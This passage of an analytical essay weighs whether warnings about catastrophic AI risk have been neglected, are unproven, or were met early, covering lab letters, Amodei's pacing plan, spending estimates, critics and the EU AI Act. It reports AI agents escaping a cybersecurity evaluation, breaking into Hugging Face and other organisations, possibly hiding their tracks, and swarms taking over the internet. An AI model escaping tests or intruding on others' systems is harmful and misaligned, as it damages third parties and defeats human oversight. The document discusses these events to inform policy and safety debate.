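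The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that they were asking for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, which made the letter easier to sign. Not all of them wanted a slowdown. One Google employee thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

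OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter within a day or so, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). The employees had addressed the letter to the US government, but almost seven weeks later Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response in Washington (*As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*). Late in September the White House agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline may help the two governments handle an accident, but it does not enable them to slow AI development.

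### A resignation and an essay

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher previously at OpenAI, publicly resigned. He wrote that both companies professed deep concern while speeding towards superhuman systems. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes him accusing the laboratories of "gambling with our lives" and warning that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as intended, put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%.

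Coxon's post was mainly an accusation, but it got more attention in Congress than the employees' letter had. Democrats and some Republicans proposed investigating the companies. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, called the warnings a coordinated media operation. When a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI causing human extinction, he said he had none and worried instead about what would happen if the United States did not win the race.

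On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, became the first head of a leading laboratory to publish a plan for slowing progress. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He thought that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps:

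1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

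Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said laboratories should rely on independent evaluators and advisers, and that Altman and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely. Trump called the fears a hoax and rejected new rules. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described the plan as an attempt to hold back China.

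Amodei's rivals thus matched the step a company can take alone. The second and third steps need agreements, and nobody has yet made one that limits the pace of development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that the industry should not set its own pace, least of all on the advice of the company winning the race.

Anthropic released a new model ten days after the essay. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next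 AI model to January*. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of its agents escaped onto the internet.

The table places each warning on the five steps of response, counting only what people did about its main request.

| Warning | Main request | Addressed to | Response by early December 2026 |
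|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Laboratories, then governments | Noticed (step 1), but nobody paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Nobody in particular | Studied, and answered with promises (steps 2 and 3) |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Nobody named, though only states could do it | Noticed (step 1), but no prohibition |
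| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing automated AI research | US government | Companies' endorsements and a hotline with China (step 3 at most) |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | No specific measure | Anthropic and OpenAI | Noticed (step 1), with proposals for investigations |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Outside evaluators, then agreed limits on pace | Companies, then governments | Promises (step 3), some already begun, but no agreed limits |

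None of the warnings' main requests has become a binding rule. The warnings that made the most progress left their audience free to choose a response, or included something a company could do without waiting for its rivals. The two that asked for a stop made no progress. Even the promises have weakened in practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but says companies are not giving them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets.

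### How much effort goes into safety

Neglect can also be measured by how much money and effort goes into preparedness, but the evidence is thin because companies publish so little. In September 2026, Anthropic released some figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. Anthropic called this estimate conservative because it classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

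Sources disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. Soni gives it as safety's share of the research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) gives it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven research, which would not be a measure of safety work. The 6% figure is therefore more reliable.

Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort because some safety research depends more on skilled people than on processors, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors devotes about 80 pages to risks, the Hindustan Times reports, and says that the company must divide limited funds between computing, staff and safety, but it does not say how much money goes to safety.

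There is little to compare the 6% with. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI, but it dissolved the team less than a year later. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post on what companies publish, found that safety research had fallen steadily as a share of Anthropic's publications. The post acknowledges that this may be only because the company's product teams began to publish more. Safety research can also grow while its share falls, if total research grows faster.

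Nobody has shown what the right share is, and Hinton's figure of one third is an expert's judgement with no published calculation behind it. Still, a company whose chief executive says safety work needs time to catch up could presumably give it more than 6%. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 employees suggests it agrees.

Public spending started low. Britain announced £100 million for its AI taskforce in April 2023. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American AI Safety Institute, which has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These opening sums are a poor guide to present budgets, but they show how much the two governments first thought the problem deserved.

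Emergency powers may be the larger gap. In April 2026 a university student who had interviewed safety researchers argued in The Progressive that no American body had the authority to shut down a dangerous AI system at the start of a crisis. California gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents, which is too slow for a fast-moving emergency. The column somewhat overstates the point, because California shortens the deadline to 24 hours when lives are in imminent danger, a president has broad general emergency powers, and the European Commission can demand that a developer withdraw a model. But without an emergency plan, officials who have never practised using these powers on an AI system would have to work out whom to call and what to switch off while the harm was spreading.

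### What an economist would spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, offers a way to judge whether such sums are too small. Jones estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its annual output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

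His reasoning starts from the value of a statistical life. American agencies value a small reduction in the risk of death at a rate of about $10 million per life saved. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

to each person, which is more than the country's annual output per head of about $86,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 per person a year, or almost 6% of output. That would be the most worth paying for measures that removed the whole risk. Jones then allowed for measures that remove only part of it, and concluded that spending at least 1% of output a year could be justified, even if people cared nothing for future generations. For the United States that is about $300 billion a year.

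The result depends heavily on how well the spending works, and there are hardly any data on that. If the spending removed only a tenth of a 1% risk, the justified sum would fall to about $170 billion a year, or to $17 billion if it removed a hundredth. Even $17 billion is 1,700 times what Congress allowed the institute in 2024, although private spending would also count towards that sum.

Two other assumptions are open to dispute. Economists infer the value of a statistical life largely from the extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, and that value may not apply to a disaster that kills everyone at once. The 1% risk is a guess. A sceptic who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller would divide every figure by a thousand, so $17 million a year would be enough in the last case, and the early public budgets would look reasonable.

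Jones's method also shows that the case for acting on a risk depends on whether the action would work and what damage it would do, as well as on how likely the risk is. Sanger and Volz recall a doctrine that leaves out both considerations, the "1 percent doctrine" of Dick Cheney, vice-president at the time of the 2001 attacks. It required the government to act on even a remote chance of a nuclear-armed al-Qaeda. By that standard, Hubinger's 10% would be more than enough to require action now.

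### Ignored or refused

The claim that the warnings went unheeded is weakest where they asked for something vague. A government could say it had made reducing the risk of extinction a "global priority" by holding a summit, a critic could reply that no summit is enough, and neither could prove the other wrong. The comparison with nuclear war makes the phrase more specific, since states responded to that danger with treaties, inspectors and permanent institutions, and nothing on that scale exists for AI. But those institutions came after the destruction of Hiroshima. The comparison with pandemics sets a much lower standard, because most governments were poorly prepared for the one that began in 2019.

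The pause letter was specific, but some people did not neglect it. They considered it and rejected it for stated reasons. Amodei now argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act as agents or deceive people to any serious degree. He writes that studying them to learn how to control later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

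This is a good argument against pausing to do laboratory research. It is weaker against the rest of the letter, whose signatories also wanted the time for shared safety protocols and outside audits. Companies could have set those up without more capable models to study, and Amodei's own first step in 2026 was to let outsiders check a developer's practices. He also gave his reasons three and a half years after the letter, as the head of a company that would have had to pause. Neither his argument nor the objections from Altman and Gates are evidence that any government weighed the drawbacks of a moratorium against its benefits.

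Supporters of a prohibition have also received an answer from Amodei (2026), whose *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that its benefits would be great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to think they could not. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he expects to notice the danger in time, or say whether he would want a pause that included every country. If he would, the obstacle is the lack of an agreement between states, and in July the employees had asked for a means of reaching and checking one.

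Their request is the hardest to justify refusing. They named the government that should act, asked it only to prepare, and had the support of two leading developers. Trump's argument that the United States must stay ahead of China is a reason against slowing down alone, but not against developing tools that would bind both countries. The government's best defence is that it has had only four months. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University told Sanger and Volz that when a technology grows exponentially, any response comes either too early or too late, and that the world has already missed its chance to be too early. His argument applies to any technology that improves this fast, so it can justify urgency about AI only if there is also good evidence that AI is dangerous.

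## The case that the risk is too unproven for the comparison

People who hold the unproven-risk view mostly accept that AI can do serious damage, but they deny that any evidence of a coming catastrophe is comparable to the evidence about asbestos and leaded petrol. Their arguments are largely independent, so one can be wrong without weakening the others.

### No victims and no agreed model

British factory inspectors reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898. In 1924 workers died at an American refinery that made the lead additive for petrol. Doctors could examine the victims, and researchers could later compare people with heavier and lighter exposure to the dust or the lead. Human extinction has never happened, so nobody can study it this way, and experts have no agreed model for calculating how likely AI is to cause it.

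Even how AI would cause a catastrophe is vague, according to GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026). Pressed for specifics, Jacob Coxon suggested that AI might synthesise a new virus or bring down critical infrastructure by hacking. GZERO counts these as crises that could kill people without ending civilisation. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), two long-standing critics of environmental alarmism object to "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They want people to examine the pathways to disaster, and the assumptions and mathematics behind these precise-looking figures.

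The editorial *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (The Korea Times, 2026) cites three large reviews, including the International AI Safety Report that Bengio chairs, to show that experts have reached no consensus on extinction. That is fair, but it doesn't mean experts agree that the danger is absent. The editorial also claims that numerous technical analyses have found extinction all but implausible, but it doesn't name any.

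Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the objection more precise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call a risk speculative if nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further observation could settle it. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because no measurement can show whether it will happen. They consider a catastrophe caused by AI acting against its makers' intent to be by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

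A speculative risk can still be worth acting on, and 2% was the right figure for YR4 until better measurements arrived. What changes is the value of waiting. Take again a 2% chance of a $10 trillion loss and a measure that would remove a tenth of the risk, and suppose the measure costs $15 billion. Acting at once gains $20 billion on average for $15 billion, a net $5 billion. Now suppose that research could first establish whether the danger is real. In 98 cases out of 100 the government would then spend nothing, and in the other two it would spend $15 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1 trillion. The average net gain is

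0.02 × ($1,000 billion − $15 billion) = $19.7 billion.

Waiting is worth almost four times as much as acting at once if the answer comes in time, and nothing if it comes too late. Waiting is therefore better only if the chance of a timely answer is above about one in four (5 ÷ 19.7), leaving aside the cost of the research. Astronomers knew they had until 2032, but nobody knows the equivalent date for AI. People who consider the risk unproven and people who consider it neglected disagree in large part about how much time is left.

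A danger that would kill everyone at once cannot have past victims, so a rule of waiting for victims would forbid precautions against it however strong the other evidence was. The lack of victims matters more for assigning blame than for deciding whether to take precautions. A manufacturer who ignored dying workers did something worse than a government that is slow to act on an argument.

### AI as normal technology

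Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that there is plenty of time. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says that existential threats are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them. But he expects AI's large effects to take decades, because companies have to turn a new method into products and then reorganise their work around those products.

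Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. An AI system that performs well in a test controls nothing until somebody gives it control, which organisations usually do in stages. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They treat deception by AI models as an engineering problem, since developers can detect it by inspecting a model's internal workings and using other AI systems.

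"AI as Normal Technology" argues that ordinary regulation can deal with companies that neglect safety as they race each other, as it did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo was the most cautious and did best. Cruise was more aggressive, and losing its licence was a big reason it fell behind.

For catastrophic risks, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) recommends resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over trying to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. It argues that states could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and rivals can match the best models within months. The paper favours funding security testing in hospitals and power grids, and screening orders of synthetic biological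 material. These defences also work against human attackers. Programs that automatically search software for flaws are a precedent. They have outperformed people for years, and although anyone could download them, they became standard tools for defenders.

The paper calls a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts an activity before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not cause the harm themselves, or bypasses normal law-making. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, a statute requiring audits is far less extraordinary than an executive order blocking a model's release.

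*AI as Normal Technology* describes what its authors consider the median outcome and gives no probabilities, as they state in their summary of the essay. This is a weakness because a forecast can be right about the median and still leave a 5% chance of disaster, and the case for precautions depends on that chance. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, concedes that the essay is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035. Its author thinks the more important question is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

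Slow adoption also offers little protection against attackers, who do not have to reorganise a company before using AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. It does not protect against accidents inside a laboratory either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation, before any customer had adopted them.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026), the two authors responded that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still think dangerous behaviour will become apparent gradually, because the agents attracted wide publicity while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. *On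 the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) adds that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's computers.

Narayanan and Kapoor now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want urgent investment in AI control, meaning safeguards outside the model, such as limits on what an agent can reach. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack, but that containing more capable agents may require further research. The events of 2026 therefore weakened their confidence in companies more than their case for resilience. The next failure may not be as visible or as small as this attack, since agents may get better at hiding.

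Calling AI a "normal" technology is not very reassuring. Derek Thompson, a journalist who doubts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the risks, notes that by their own account a new technology normally goes through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. For asbestos and leaded petrol, which were also normal technologies, that period lasted decades. Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative to drastic prevention is to build resilience, but they admit that American governments have done little of that either, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

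### The limits of current methods

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, doubts that present methods can produce the machine people fear. He argues that large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, lack the understanding of the physical world they would need to plan, and that making them larger will not give them that understanding. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that neural networks remain unreliable on problems unlike those they trained on. Both were still making these arguments in 2026. An August 2026 essay in *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, reports early evidence from two case studies that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

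If these critics are right, an intelligence explosion is further off than Coxon and Amodei think. But the argument applies only to current methods. LeCun himself is trying to develop better ones, and if he or anyone else succeeds, the problem of control will return.

A system also does not need general intelligence to be dangerous. AI abilities are jagged, so a model may excel at one task and do poorly at another that people find easier. Narayanan and Kapoor say they misjudged cybersecurity because they neglected this unevenness. A model that cannot run an office might still find flaws in a hospital's software faster than the hospital can repair them. The incidents of 2026 did not settle whether current methods can reach human-level intelligence, but they made the lack of it a weaker reason not to worry. Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter despite his low opinion of the technology.

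### Publicity and distraction

Other critics argue that the warnings benefit AI companies. When the one-sentence extinction statement appeared in May 2023, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called it a media stunt. In VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* (2023), she said that it made the companies' technology look more powerful than it was and drew attention from harms already under way, such as biased systems, exploitative labour and surveillance. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, called the statement a misdirection that suited the companies' business model. She wanted attention on whether the companies had consent to use people's data, whether their systems were legal, and what false information those systems produced.

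The companies' behaviour gave the critics some support. A week before the statement, Sam Altman had suggested that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union because of the draft AI Act. A chief executive who endorses a "global priority" but resists a particular law has committed himself to very little. TechTarget's *AI existential risk* reports a similar complaint about open letters in general from Abhishek Gupta, an AI ethicist, who found it hard to sign letters that mainly signalled virtue and led to no tangible action.

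The criticism has changed with events. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two prominent critics of the technology industry, for the view that talk of a superintelligent takeover hides a concentration of economic and computing power. GZERO points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. It argues that claims that AI is very powerful excite investors, while a slowdown would suit companies struggling to finance and build data centres.

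Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, applies the charge to the Hugging Face attack in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* (2026). She thinks talk of rogue agents suits OpenAI because it makes the models look powerful and excuses the company for neglecting basic engineering. If she is right, a company whose head had warned of extinction failed to take known precautions. That would count against the idea of a mysterious new danger, but it would support the neglect view's complaint about how the companies behave.

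A motive to exaggerate is a reason to check a claim, but it does not make the claim false. Wiener and Good had no AI company to promote, Hinton left one so that he could speak, and Coxon resigned to give his warning. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, saying that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Senior employees also tend to own more shares, so his remark does not rule out self-interest.

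Costly actions are better evidence of sincerity than statements. In 2026 OpenAI withheld a model over safety concerns, and Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to do either. A shortage of computing power could explain some of Anthropic's delay, but not OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model. The charge that these companies only want publicity is therefore harder to defend than it was in 2023.

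The claim about distraction is separate, because even a sincere warning could crowd out other problems. If it did, legislators should have lost interest in the ordinary harms of AI after 2023, but American state legislators introduced about 700 bills related to AI in 2024, by Narayanan and Kapoor's count. Narayanan and Kapoor also think regulators were concentrating on how people use AI rather than on how companies develop it. By early 2025 policymakers were turning their attention away from the risk of extinction, according to *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (Brookings, 2025). However, attention is limited, and bills measure it only roughly.

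Scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, show that people can rank the dangers differently and still want action on both. The 2025 article approves of the shift towards more urgent risks, which it says should take most of policymakers' time, but adds that they must also understand the existential threat as AI approaches human abilities. In September 2026, several Brookings scholars discussed that threat in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* (Brookings, 2026), and two of the institution's experts discussed whether fear of extinction was overshadowing immediate threats in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (Brookings, 2026). Their colleague Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argued that self-regulation is not enough in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026).

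The Korea Times editorial is sceptical of the extinction warnings, but it calls on Congress to make companies confidentially disclose dangerous capabilities and incidents. It also calls for clearer liability rules and public funding for research on controlling AI. A person can therefore reject the extinction warnings and still think current preparations are inadequate.

### The charge of crying wolf

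Some people dismiss warnings about AI because earlier fears about new technology came to nothing. GZERO cites newspaper reports on the dangers of radio and the scribes who smashed early printing presses. Most such fears were about lost jobs or local accidents rather than the end of humanity. In 2008 a few people did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly rejected that idea, whereas some of the leading AI specialists are themselves warning about AI.

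A more specific version of the charge is that people have repeatedly predicted an AI catastrophe that did not occur. A prediction can fail in this way only if it names an event and a date. Vinge came closest to making such a prediction. He expected superhuman machines to become possible within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023, and the human era to end soon afterward. Good's forecast for the twentieth century did fail, but he was predicting that an ultraintelligent machine would be built, not that a disaster would occur.

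A comparable failure is hard to find among the prominent warnings since 2023. The pause letter and the extinction statement gave no date for a catastrophe. Hinton estimated in 2023 that AI would surpass humans within 5 to 20 years, a range that runs to 2043. Critics often treat requests for caution as failed predictions. OpenAI delayed the full release of its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules in 2023 for models no more powerful than some that companies had already released. That proposal was arguably too cautious, but it was not a prediction.

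Nobody seems to have checked AI warnings as systematically as researchers once checked 88 alleged false alarms about other hazards, so there may be failed warnings that few people remember. The deadlines for some other warnings haven't passed yet. Amodei's estimate of when a swarm of agents might take over much of the internet extends to September 2027, and Coxon's warning covers the period to the end of the decade. Both men spoke of what could happen, so their warnings are hard to refute.

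Quiet years are in fact weak evidence against a low probability. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the chance of catastrophe over ten years is 10%, roughly the level Evan Hubinger named, or 0.1%. After ten years without a catastrophe, her confidence in the higher figure should be

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47.

After ten years without a disaster, her confidence in the higher figure falls only from 50% to 47%. Had that figure been 99%, her confidence in it would have fallen to about 1%. The charge of crying wolf is much stronger against people who call disaster nearly certain within a fixed period than against people who call it possible. But the same arithmetic supports the Breakthrough Journal's complaint. If ten years without a disaster barely lower confidence in a claim, the claim needs some other kind of test.

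### The cost of acting wrongly

The last argument is that a badly chosen precaution can itself do harm, which would matter even to someone who accepts the danger. The case for restraint is strongest on emergency powers, and events in 2026 strengthened it. In November 2026 the Cato Institute warned that officials might shut down models for political reasons, citing how the White House had used its framework for evaluating models and how it had treated Anthropic. Kapoor and Narayanan had already called the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk a worrying example of control over AI companies.

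Cato wants a named agency to have to prove its case at a court hearing, with faster review when the danger is imminent. It also wants to clarify liability. An employer can be liable for harm an employee does in the course of business, but Cato thinks current law does not treat harm by a company's AI agent the same way. Making companies pay for such harm would give them a reason to contain their agents without giving officials any power over what a model may output.

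But a hearing takes time. The attack on Hugging Face went on for days, long enough for an expedited hearing if anyone had known about it. A faster attack might be over before a judge could read the application. *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (The Progressive, 2026) instead calls for legal authority to shut down a dangerous system the moment a crisis begins. A law could combine the two by allowing a shutdown of a few hours that lapses unless a judge confirms it. An administration could still abuse this power by timing a short shutdown to hurt a company, but the time limit would reduce the damage.

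Heavy regulation could also entrench the largest companies. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that serious attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would require licences and limits on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than a university or a new firm can. Regulation might therefore leave fewer companies with more power, which Kapoor and Narayanan consider a bigger problem than AI accidents. Legislators can reduce this effect by imposing duties only on large developers, as the FRONTIER Act does. This works for audits and published safety plans, but not for a ban on open-weight models, which would affect everyone who uses them.

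Restrictions may also block useful work. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) argues that a system able to design a deadly virus might also help to develop a vaccine against it, so a ban would take away the remedy along with the danger. The R Street Institute (2023), a think tank that favours limited government, called bans and pauses futile because many nations would never go along with them. Both are serious objections to a prohibition, but they are much weaker objections to outside audits, tests or an emergency plan, which leave companies free to develop vaccines and do not depend on every country joining.

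Waiting also has political drawbacks. Cato and The Progressive disagree about how quickly officials should be able to act, but both want Congress to write the rules beforehand. If a president used his general emergency powers to shut down a company's model without such rules in place, the company would have no clear standard to hold him to.

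## The case that governments and companies have responded early

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws about the most capable AI models before any AI catastrophe has happened. On the early-response view, this sets AI apart from asbestos and leaded petrol, which killed workers long before governments restricted them. Whether the response is early depends on which of the five steps of response each measure has reached, and on when one starts counting.

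### Summits and safety institutes

In November 2023, five months after the extinction statement, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government (2023) called a world-first agreement. The signatories acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as Chambers reported in Technology Record.

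The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) created no duties. Its signatories only encourage developers to be open about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities. The next day, ten countries, the EU and the main Western developers recognised the importance of working together on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). China was not in this smaller group. With the declaration, governments therefore took the first step, which was to notice the danger and say so.

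The summit also led to some study, which is the second step. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute and that Yoshua Bengio would lead a report on the state of the science. That report became the International AI Safety Report. The United States set up its own institute the same month, and other countries followed.

The British and American institutes test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault, so they rely on the access developers agree to give. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let the American institute test new models before and after release.

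Voluntary access to AI models can be unreliable, as European officials found in 2026. OpenAI gave the European Commission, the EU's executive, access to a new model, IAPP reports, while Anthropic was still under pressure to do the same with its Mythos model. Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it from August, when its legal powers began. The British and American institutes have no date set for gaining such powers.

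Later summits did not strengthen the declaration. The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced promises from companies. The Paris summit of February 2025 dealt more with economic opportunity, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its closing statement. Before the next one, in India in February 2026, Bengio told Transformer that he did not expect any treaties. He still valued the summits because they help countries coordinate informally.

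### Where safety frameworks came from

Safety frameworks were the companies' main contribution. A typical framework works like this:

1. The developer names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon.
2. It tests each new model for that capability.
3. If a model has it, the developer applies safeguards chosen in advance, such as stronger protection against theft of the model.
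4. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer holds the model back.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, while the British government was urging leading companies to publish theirs before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised in Seoul that month to publish a framework before the Paris summit. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This conditional promise to stop went beyond what any government had required of them by law. But each company sets its own threshold, judges whether it has reached it, and can rewrite its framework later, as some have done. The commitments belong at the third step.

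A published plan is also not necessarily a good one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces grades that the Future of Life Institute gave seven developers in summer 2025 for their plans to manage extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic got the best grade, a D. Google DeepMind got a D minus, and the other five, including OpenAI and Meta, failed. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so it may grade harshly, and the grades are more than a year old. They are still a reason not to treat a large number of published frameworks as proof of preparedness.

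### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act was the first law to impose binding duties on developers because of what their most capable models might do. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model itself, according to the law firm Steptoe. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, developers must:

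- test the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from intruders.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that for the first year the AI Office could only engage informally with companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel them. The Commission can demand documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model itself, including by accessing the source code, and under *Article 93* it can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

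The Commission used the mildest of these powers within a month, sending its first formal requests for information in late August. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and it mostly concerned copyright, so much of this first wave of enforcement was unrelated to catastrophic risk.

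OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents, in which their agents broke into outside organisations. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since (date from Diário de Notícias, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*).

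Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that the Commission could still open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), although Euronews described all this as an investigation. In late November the Commission was still gathering information, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported no fines and no restrictions on any model. The AI Act has reached the fourth step and just begun the fifth.

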